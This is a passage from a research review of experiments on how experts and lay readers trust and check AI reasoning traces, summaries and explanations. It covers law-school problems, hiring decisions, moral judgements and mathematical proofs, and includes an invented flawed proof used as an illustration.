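| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Readers with traces became more lenient, as Palod and colleagues argue, but they also had the highest discrimination of any group, marginally above readers who saw arguments on both sides. These two groups were equally accurate, at about 60%. Traces mainly helped readers accept right answers, while two-sided arguments also helped them reject wrong ones. The two-sided version is therefore better where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

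Each group had only about 25 people, each judging four right and four wrong answers, so all of these differences are uncertain. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of traces would run from about 2 to 28 points for right answers and from −14 to +14 for wrong ones. The interval for the difference between the two effects, which measures whether traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones, would run from about −4 to +34. The real intervals are wider, because each person made eight judgements and half of the problems were the same for everyone. Traces probably made people accept more right answers. The study doesn't establish that they help people tell right from wrong, but it isn't good evidence that they don't.

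The traces look somewhat better when the results are split by familiarity. Among problems that readers thought they might solve with more time, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and 62% with the trace. Among problems they could not solve, it was 47% and 59%. The overall comparison partly hides this, because by chance the people who saw only the answer claimed to know it far more often (about 35 judgements, against 11 in the trace group). Part of the gain may be luck, since readers who saw only the answer did slightly worse than guessing on these problems. Still, readers who did not know the answer were the ones who needed the reasoning, and Palod and colleagues write that traces and summaries helped those who could not solve the problem.

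Participants were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace helpful. After each judgement, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they said it had, they had accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they said it had not, they had accepted 53% and 22%. Because participants rated the trace after deciding about the answer, these figures don't show that a critical attitude to the trace protects people. Someone who had just rejected an answer would naturally call the trace unhelpful, whatever had made them suspicious.

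The third experiment by Jones and colleagues also suggests that arguments can persuade and inform people at once. Some participants talked to the model, while others saw only a line naming the supposedly correct answer. In the early rounds without feedback, people who saw only the line accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones that contradicted their own. Those who talked to the model accepted 81% and 48%. The conversations increased acceptance of false answers, but increased acceptance of true ones much more. This may be partly because the model occasionally gave up a false position when a participant resisted, but almost never gave up a true one.

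### Judging first

In the dermatology experiments, physicians seemed to defer more when the AI's diagnosis came before their own, though the difference was uncertain. If the order matters, readers who commit to a judgement before they see the model's reasoning should be less likely to defer to it.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested people who had that protection and also knew something the model did not. The 752 participants, recruited online, learned the task from ten past hiring decisions and then decided whether to hire job candidates. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both had scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also received a score for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them the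 model did not have this score. Participants made each decision themselves first and could revise it after seeing the model's recommendation. They received 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

One group saw no reasoning, while the others saw a brief or an extensive version. Both versions were edited from Gemini's raw reasoning, so they resembled the summaries in commercial products more than full traces. The extensive version contained three lines of thought leading to the recommendation, and the brief one kept only the first.

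| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When participants had the extra score, those who saw reasoning agreed with the model about 4 points more often than those who did not, and the score improved their accuracy less. Both reductions in the accuracy gain are statistically significant. Longer reasoning did not raise agreement noticeably more than brief reasoning did.

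So forming a judgment before reading the model's reasoning does not fully prevent that reasoning from influencing people, even when they know the model is missing an important fact. The experiment can't show how much judging first helps, because every participant did it. People who read the reasoning first might have agreed with the model much more.

"Crowds out" is also a strong description of the effect. Participants who saw reasoning still got between 82% and 89% of the benefit that the others got from the extra score, and they clearly relied on the model less once they had the score. Some of the missing benefit may not be a loss, because the benefit is measured as the difference between accuracy with and without the extra score. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when participants and the model had the same information, so participants who saw reasoning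 started from a higher level and would gain less even if their final decisions were just as good.

The participants were not experts, but experts are often in a similar situation. A physician may have noticed something about a patient that is not in the notes she gave the model. Chen and colleagues think that experts could resist the model's reasoning better because they are more confident in what they know, or worse if the reasoning uses the authoritative jargon of their field. The participants' task was also easier in one respect, because their private information was a number from 1 to 5 and they had ten past cases showing how much it mattered. A physician's private information may be only an impression that the patient looks more ill than the test results suggest, which is harder to weigh against a page of orderly reasoning.

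## Whether findings on short explanations hold for full reasoning traces

Most experiments so far used text that takes a minute or two to read. The step-by-step explanations that helped radiologists averaged about 190 words, and the dermatology explanations were a few bullet points. A full reasoning trace is generally thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) long, according to *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes traces with tens to hundreds of interdependent steps, in which one bad step can affect everything after it.

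A trace may also show a model trying an approach, expressing doubt about it, abandoning it and starting again. Short explanations usually leave all this out, so it is unclear whether findings about how experts and lay readers respond to them apply to traces.

### What each view predicts

If expertise protects readers from trusting faulty reasoning, full traces should widen the gap between experts and lay readers. A full trace has many more intermediate claims for an expert to check, but it gives a lay reader no better way of checking them.

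The gap in trust between experts and lay readers could shrink if different features persuade each group. Lay readers may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Experts may be reassured when a model corrects itself, because careful colleagues do the same.

If experts reject too much sound reasoning, full traces should make this worse, because they show faults that the model later fixed. If expertise alone gives little protection against flawed reasoning, length is a problem for experts as well as lay readers. A specialist who would find the flaw in a 190-word explanation may not look for it in a 5,000-word trace, and may instead judge the answer by what she already knows.

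### What length and visible errors say about the answer

Whether these reactions would be mistakes depends on how length and self-correction relate to accuracy. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) analysed traces from ten models on mathematical and scientific problems. Among traces for the same question, shorter ones were more often right, as were those with a smaller share of text reviewing earlier steps. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a similar result for DeepSeek R1 on clinical questions, where responses under 5,000 characters were strongly associated with correct answers.

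A reader who is reassured by length or repeated checking may therefore be trusting a trace more when they should trust it less. But it would be hard to apply the opposite rule and distrust traces for these features. A reader usually sees only one trace for a question, and it may be long because the question is hard.

Visible errors in the reasoning are also weaker evidence of a wrong answer than they seem. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps models used to reach their final answers and found that most of the erroneous steps were not among them. Often the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. An expert who rejects an answer because of a real mistake in the reasoning may therefore be rejecting a conclusion that didn't depend on that mistake.

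The share of errors in a trace that the model doesn't rely on varies with the model and the question. For GPT-oss, a family of models from OpenAI whose full traces are public, this share was low on competition mathematics and much higher on multiple-choice science questions. A reader therefore can't assume that an error in a trace is harmless. She has to work out whether the model relied on it, which takes more effort than noticing it.

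### Full traces and summaries on law-school problems

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on trace format. The researchers recruited 570 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analysed the results of 559. These 559 were 41 years old on average, and about 72% had a university degree. Each person solved ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem. The researchers chose problems on which the models were right five times out of ten.

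One group saw only the answer. Another saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The third saw a full trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer, which was meant to encourage them to think before seeing it.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Trace summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they believed they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
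| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Task load, from 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Average time taken | 43 minutes | 51 minutes | 59 minutes |

The comparison between answers and summaries is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust without improving results. Calculated from these figures, the 95% confidence interval for their effect on the score runs from about −0.4 to +0.2 problems, so any benefit was small. People who saw summaries or traces rated their confidence in the model's answers at about 77 out of 100, although the model got only half of the problems right when the researchers tested it.

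People who saw full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than those who saw only the answer. The score alone does not show whether they followed more wrong answers or rejected more right ones. The distribution of scores weakly suggests that they followed the model more. Someone who always copied the model would score exactly 5, and the full-trace group's scores were closer to 5 and less spread out than the other groups' scores. If readers in both groups accepted 90% of the right answers, those who saw only the answer corrected about 34% of the wrong ones, and those who saw full traces about 19%.

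The format alone can't be assumed to explain all of this. GPT-5's full traces are not available, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group. The two models did equally well on the chosen problems in an advance test, but one may have made more convincing mistakes. Both models also answered live during the experiment, so their accuracy may have differed from the advance test. Only the full-trace group had to press a button to get the answer.

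All three groups believed they had solved about eight problems, so full traces did not make people think they had done better. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most only because it solved the fewest problems.

The result is also the opposite of what Palod and colleagues found in their experiment, where R1 traces seemed to help people judge answers. Neither experiment shows conclusively whether full traces help, because theirs was small and this one changed both the model and the format.

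It is unclear how closely people read the traces. The full-trace group finished eight minutes sooner on average than the summary group, but GPT-5 may have taken longer to respond. About a tenth of the full-trace group described the trace as a burden, and some asked the model to shorten it. About 35% of this group said they used the model mainly as a source of answers, compared with 27% of the summary group, though this difference could be due to chance. Only about a fifth said they had worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's.

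The study's closest measure of expertise is whether participants had taken the LSAT before. The 39 who had solved 5.56 problems on average, compared with 5.95 for everyone else. The difference could easily be chance, and having taken the test does not imply training in logic. With about 13 such people per format, the study could not have shown whether they read traces differently. Participants who said they planned and monitored their own thinking when using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.18).

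### Traces that readers find hard to follow

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked Prolific participants to rate reasoning on questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. Each person saw five examples in one of four forms: an R1 trace, a summary of it in under 100 words, a post-hoc explanation, or a short trace that a program had built from the relevant facts. There were 25 people for each form. (The paper gives the total as 100 in some places and 125 in another.)

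| Average rating | R1 trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Program-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

(Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but they look like means.)

R1's traces came last on every measure of interpretability. The low rating for consistency matters most here, because the traces appear to come from questions that R1 had answered correctly. Readers may have thought that sound reasoning conflicted with the facts because it was hard to follow. That could lead them to reject it, but readers in this study didn't have to accept or reject anything, and the study didn't compare them by expertise.

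The two experiments had different results on effort. Bhambri and colleagues' readers found R1's traces exhausting, while Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference in task load between formats. One possible reason is that Bhambri and colleagues asked people to rate whether they could follow every step, so they had to try to follow them all. People solving LSAT problems in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment could skim the trace for the answer. If so, the ratings reflect the effort of reading a trace closely, and the LSAT experiment is closer to how people read when they aren't asked to follow every step.

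Experts are not necessarily more willing to make the effort to read a full trace. They may read it faster because they know the vocabulary, but they also need it less if they can judge the answer directly.

### Doubt and contradiction

A full trace often expresses doubt, which the short explanations in earlier experiments rarely did. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how expressing doubt or confidence affects trust. The 68 participants, recruited on Prolific and all with university degrees, saw answers to six simple factual questions, each with a rationale a few sentences long. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate error. Some ended with a sentence expressing confidence in the reasoning, some with one expressing doubt, and some with neither.

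Participants accepted 96% of answers that came with a sentence expressing confidence, 84% of those with a sentence expressing doubt and 91% of those with neither. They accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. The sentence about confidence therefore affected acceptance at least as much as the correctness of the rationale did.

In the published example, the flawed rationale first puts Miami in California, then says the city is on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. If the other flawed rationales were similar, the answers were all correct, and readers who rejected them because of a flaw were worse off. This would be a small version of the mistake readers can make with a full trace, when they reject a correct answer because of an error the model later abandoned. But the acceptance rate was still 86%, so most readers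 did not make this mistake.

Participants' comments show why self-correction could either raise or lower trust. Some said they trusted the model more when it corrected itself, while others became suspicious when the reasoning and the answer seemed to disagree. The same passage in a trace can produce both reactions, because a correction contradicts something the model wrote earlier.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that contradictions in short explanations can be a useful warning. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions using prepared responses from a fictional model. Adding an explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied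 less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation.

Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The researchers had not added them on purpose, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to full reasoning traces, where a contradiction often just means that the model has revised an earlier step. A reader who treats every contradiction as a sign of a wrong answer would reject a lot of sound reasoning.

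Some evidence shows how people react to self-checking in longer text, but it doesn't separate experts from lay readers. *Think²* (2026) reports that human evaluators found traces more trustworthy when the model explicitly planned, monitored and evaluated its work. The same structure made models better at correcting their errors, so the evaluators may have been right to trust it more. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in long traces had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. Some focused on the initial plan, others on key assumptions or on signs that the model was struggling. Several checked claims against a web search or their own knowledge, which should be easier for experts.

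### Finding errors in six formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) directly measured how well people found errors. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. The questions involved school arithmetic, facts from several documents, and logic. The researchers had inserted one error at a known step in some of the text.

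Readers identified errors most accurately in the simplest format, which GPT-5 produced when told to think step by step. They wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct examples and found the exact location of 95.5% of the inserted errors. They slightly preferred a format in which the model made a plan and then carried it out, but with that format they wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of correct examples and located only 57.1% of the inserted errors. Splitting the problem into smaller questions led to the most false alarms (20.8%), though readers still located 90.5% of the errors. Many readers thought this format was the best for catching mistakes.

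The differences in false alarms could easily be chance, since the percentages are consistent with two false alarms in 26 judgements for the simplest format and five in 24 for the worst. The gap in locating errors is much larger, and it suggests that readers don't always prefer the formats they can check most easily.

This doesn't show that people can find errors in full traces. The examples averaged fewer than four steps, and each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without. By the third or fourth version, a reader could probably have noticed an error by comparing it with the others. Someone reading a single trace of several thousand words has no correct version to compare it with. Lim and colleagues asked about participants' technical background, but their main results don't compare people by expertise.

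### Which findings about experts may not carry over

A limited search of preprints and medical papers found no experiment that gave the same full traces to specialists and lay readers. Specialists who read model reasoning at length usually do so to grade it. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), three physicians with six to more than ten years of experience diagnosed cases with help from R1 or from the researchers' own system, and rated R1's reasoning as less transparent. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, one physician scored the reasoning that a chatbot disclosed for seven cases. The reasoning met all three of the study's criteria in six cases. In the seventh, the chatbot reasoned soundly to the diagnosis but chose the wrong treatment. Both studies are too small to show how often experts accept flawed traces, and no lay readers took part in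 the comparisons.

Some findings about experts probably apply to full traces. A physician can reject a diagnosis that doesn't fit the photograph whether the model wrote 50 words or 5,000. Any resistance to wrong advice in the dermatology experiments seems to have been of this kind. How well knowing the answer protects people should not depend much on the length of the reasoning, unless they are more likely to doubt what they know after reading a long argument.

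The results for step-by-step explanations in radiology are less likely to hold for full reasoning traces. Spitzer and colleagues report largely similar effects at different levels of experience, but any benefit came from a short argument that a busy radiologist could read in full. A radiologist given a trace 20 times as long may not read it, or may stop at the first passage that supports the diagnosis they already favour.

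Experts may also be less tolerant of errors in a full trace than the radiologists were of errors in short explanations. A trace may contain many mistakes, some of them elementary, and a specialist could reasonably lose patience with a model that proposes an absurd diagnosis, even if it later drops it.

The neuroscience experiments raise a similar problem. Experts there had good reason to mark down explanations that contained irrelevant material, but much of a reasoning trace is exploratory. An expert applying the same standard would mark down nearly every trace, including those that end in a sound argument.

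An experiment could test these possibilities by showing specialists and lay readers either full traces from one model or summaries of the same traces, with half the traces leading to wrong answers. It would need to record each reader's own answer beforehand and how much of the trace they read. Otherwise, a specialist who skipped the trace and relied on what she knew would look the same as one who read it and found the flaw.

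## Which kinds of flaw only an expert can see

Only some flaws take an expert to find. If a model writes that a patient has never smoked and later blames his cough on smoking, any careful reader can notice the contradiction. If it recommends a drug without mentioning that the drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease, only a reader who already knows about the danger can notice the omission. Expertise might therefore help only a little with contradictions but a lot with omissions and false premises. If so, two experiments could reach different conclusions about expertise just because they used different kinds of flaw.

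### One proof with two flaws

The difference is easiest to see in mathematics, where a reader can in principle check an argument line by line. Here is an invented proof that if 12 divides the square of a positive whole number n, then 12 divides n.

1. Suppose that 12 divides n².
2. Then n² is even, so n is even too.
3. Since n² is n × n, 12 must divide one of these two factors.
4. Both factors are n, so 12 divides n.
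5. The odd number n is therefore a multiple of 12.

In the proof, n is even in line 2 but odd in line 5. Anyone who knows what "even" and "odd" mean can spot the contradiction by comparing the two lines. The slip is harmless because nothing else depends on it, and the proof reads smoothly without the word "odd".

The serious flaw is in line 3, which relies on an unstated rule that a number dividing a product must divide one of the factors. That is true of prime numbers such as 3, but 12 is not prime. It divides 6 × 6, which is 36, but not 6. A mathematician would probably question line 3 because she knows which numbers the rule covers, while a lay reader has no obvious reason to.

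He could still try some numbers and discover that something is wrong. The smallest positive number whose square is a multiple of 12 is 6, and it refutes the claim. This takes patience more than training, but it doesn't show which line is at fault. It also wouldn't work if the proof were about 6 instead of 12, because the claim would then be true. Every example would support it, but line 3 would still rely on the same false rule (6 divides 3 × 4 but neither 3 nor 4).

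A lay reader who rejects the original proof because of the word "odd" reaches the right verdict, but he might well accept a version that corrects only that word. An experiment that recorded only whether readers accepted the original proof would give him the same credit as the mathematician.

### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice some kinds of flaw more often than others. The researchers recruited 800 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one image with a short description of an everyday situation, followed by step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a verdict. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers left some of it sound and altered the rest so that it skipped an important step, contradicted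 itself, or mentioned something that was not in the image or description. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority human judgement in the dataset they used.

Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error. The table shows how many reported one. Reports of errors in sound reasoning count as false alarms in the calculation of d′.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | d′ | Reported an error, wrong verdict | d′ |
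|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | – | 27% | – |
| Omission | 31% | 1.3 | 48% | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 1.8 | 78% | 1.4 |

Omissions were the hardest to notice, whether the verdict was right or wrong. But when the verdict was right, almost half of the participants missed even contradictions, though anyone could find them.

People reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong, even in sound reasoning. They seem to have lowered their threshold for calling something an error, since d′ was no higher. It was somewhat lower, but the figures for right verdicts depend on only about four false alarms in 100 people. Some of the false alarms after wrong verdicts may also have been fair, because reasoning that leads to a conclusion most people reject arguably contains a mistake somewhere.

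Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review. The two ratings were closely correlated (0.82), and people who agreed with the verdict reported fewer errors (−0.29). Park and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that agreement makes people less attentive. But they assigned right and wrong verdicts at random, so the verdict affected how readily people reported errors.

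People who missed a flaw gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, about the same as people who read sound reasoning. Those who reported an error gave averages of 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust.

The researchers also counted how often someone missed the flaw and still gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. An appendix to the paper's 2026 revision gives rates of 35% to 42% for omissions and 9% to 14% for contradictions and invented details, depending on the verdict. The main text uses the same definition but gives 27.5% for omissions, 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. The two sets of figures don't match, since 27.5% can't be an average of 35% and 42%, but both show a much higher rate for omissions than for the other two flaws.

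Omissions may lead in this count mainly because people miss them about twice as often. In the main text's figures, about 45% of people who missed an omission gave a high rating, compared with about 46% of those who missed a contradiction. In the appendix's figures, the shares are about 64% and 40%, so people would also keep more trust after missing an omission than after missing a contradiction.

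Confident wording also made errors slightly harder to notice. About 47% of participants reported an error when the wording was neutral, and 41% did when it included words such as "definitely". Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

The researchers did not measure expertise, so their results do not show that experts have the most to offer in spotting omissions. Nobody needs professional training to judge whether an everyday action is acceptable, and participants probably knew enough to supply most of the missing steps. They may have overlooked the gaps because nothing in the text drew attention to them, or supplied the steps themselves without regarding their absence as an error. Park and colleagues suggest that some omissions seemed too obvious to mention.

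Invented details might also be much harder for lay readers to catch in other subjects. In this study, participants could compare the reasoning with the image. A patient who reads that a clinical trial showed a drug to be safe has nothing comparable to look at, so an invented trial is hard to catch for the same reason a false premise is.

Knowing what to look for may matter as much as knowing the subject. When Park and colleagues asked a language model the same general question they had asked participants, it found 31% of the omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three kinds of flaw, it found 79%, with no more false alarms. An instruction to look for missing premises raised this to 90%, but false alarms rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers did not test these instructions on people, who might respond differently. Such a test would be worthwhile because omissions were also the most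 common error in the unaltered explanations the researchers collected from six models.

### Mathematicians and students reading the same proofs

Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012) compared how 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University judged the validity of six short, human-written proofs. A camera tracked their eyes as they read. The students had good school results and had completed two semesters of proof-based mathematics, so they were novices but not lay readers.

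| Proof | Mathematicians accepting, of 12 | Students accepting, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds that a number is one more than a multiple of 3, then concludes that 3 divides it | 0 | 9 |
| 4. Assumes what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
| 6. Relies on a false claim about prime factors | 0 | 8 |
| 2. Earlier researchers considered it a genuine proof | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Gives no reason for its key step | 5 | 4 |
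| 5. Leaves several assumptions from calculus unstated | 6 | 11 |

Proofs 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians never accepted them, while the students did in 28 of 54 judgements (52%). The mathematicians accepted the other three proofs about as often as the students did (50% versus 48%), so they weren't simply stricter. Their extra training seems to have made them better at telling the clearly flawed proofs from the others.

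All six proofs were of true statements, so the mathematicians could reject the flawed ones only by finding fault with the argument. They may have remembered that a particular argument fails, since the one in proof 6 resembles a standard proof about a different set of primes. Physicians in the dermatology experiments, by contrast, may have resisted bad advice by recognizing a wrong answer. The proof results are better evidence that experts can judge reasoning separately from its conclusion than any of the medical experiments provide, though they come from 30 people at one university.

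The results give much less support to the idea that novices can find the visible flaws and need experts for the rest. The mistake in proof 1 is visible in the text, and students certainly know that one more than a multiple of 3 is not a multiple of 3, yet half of them accepted the proof. Slightly fewer accepted proof 6, which makes a false claim that a reader can refute only by thinking of a counterexample, such as 9. With 18 students, the true acceptance rate for proof 1 could be anywhere from about 29% to 71%, so there could still be a moderate difference between the two kinds of flaw.

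The eye movements may explain why students missed a mistake they knew enough to catch. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the proofs, but the students spent 55% of that time looking at formulae and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians moved between lines about 79 times per proof and the students about 53 times, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were checking whether each line followed from the one before. That habit would help a reader catch contradictions as well as missing reasons.

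They tested this interpretation on proof 6 by counting how often readers looked back one line and then returned. The mathematicians did this more than the students, and the gap was larger for lines that needed a reason connecting them to the previous one (p = 0.046). But six pairs of neighbouring lines needed a reason and only two did not, so if the counts are totals, the mathematicians would produce much the same pattern by looking back more often everywhere.

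Experts may not read the way they say they do. In earlier interviews, some mathematicians said they skim a proof for its structure before checking the details. In this experiment, mathematicians spent an average of half their reading time before first looking at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't done so during the experiment.

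The students may also have found fewer flaws than their rejections suggest. *How mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof* (Weber, 2008) describes an experiment in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a good mathematical reason. The other four were like the reader who rejects the proof about 12 because of the word "odd". If the Loughborough students were similar, far fewer than half of them understood what was wrong with the flawed proofs.

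All these readers knew that their task was to look for mistakes. A student who asks a model for a proof usually wants to understand or use it, and both students and mathematicians may check such a proof less than these readers did.

### When experts disagree about a gap

Omissions are harder to judge than contradictions, because every argument leaves something out and experts have to decide whether it matters. The key step of proof 3 is that if 3 divides n × n, then 3 divides n. This is line 3 of the invented proof with 3 in place of 12. The step is correct because 3 is prime, which proof 3 doesn't mention. Five mathematicians accepted the proof and seven did not. Of the 18 students, 14 rejected it, more than rejected any of the proofs with clear mistakes. So novices can react to a missing reason, though they may just have found the proof too short.

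Some of the mathematicians who rejected a proof may have spotted problems that others overlooked. But a later experiment suggests that mathematicians also apply different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about one calculus proof and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most did not think the objection identified a real flaw, and they did not change their minds.

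Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments were proofs. The mathematicians largely agreed about the arguments that used standard methods. They disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual.

Experts also consider who wrote an argument. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they believed a mathematician or a student had written them. That can be reasonable when a step is missing, since a mathematician can probably fill it in, while a student may not know it is missing. It is less clear what to assume about a language model, which may solve a hard problem and then skip a step it could not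 justify.

According to Scientific American, the mathematicians who graded AI proofs for First Proof counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, and some of the AI's answers were borderline. Lay readers can hardly judge whether a flaw is easy to fix. But if experts disagree about this, an experiment that treats one panel's verdict as the truth will count some defensible decisions to accept a proof as overtrust. For omissions, researchers would do better to use cases like the proof about 12, where the missing premise is plainly false.

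### Flaws outside the expert's own subject

A text can also contain a flaw that belongs to a different subject from the rest of it. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research to rate the quality of two published studies from their abstracts. One study was about food sharing among foragers and the other about job seekers with criminal records. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random, stating that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and giving an equation from an unrelated paper. The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

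| Area of degree | People | Advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The equation raised ratings significantly only in the last two groups. The studies were in anthropology and sociology, so people with degrees in the humanities or social science were probably the closest to being experts in the subject, but the equation still impressed them. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read fewer.

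Readers did not need mathematics to see that something was wrong, because neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for. Readers without mathematical training may have assumed that the equation made sense to someone, much as lay readers seem to do with jargon. Readers with that training were not impressed, but they did not clearly mark the abstract down, since the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about −6 to +3.

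The effect was fairly small, and participants rated the quality of research but did not judge whether an argument was valid. Eriksson notes that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between the groups. The medical group is too small to show whether physicians resemble scientists or social scientists in this respect.

That would be useful to know because model reasoning often draws on more than one subject. A physician who reads a model's case for a new treatment can judge whether the treatment suits the patient. But if the case depends on a misused statistical test, she may be no better able than her patient to notice the error.
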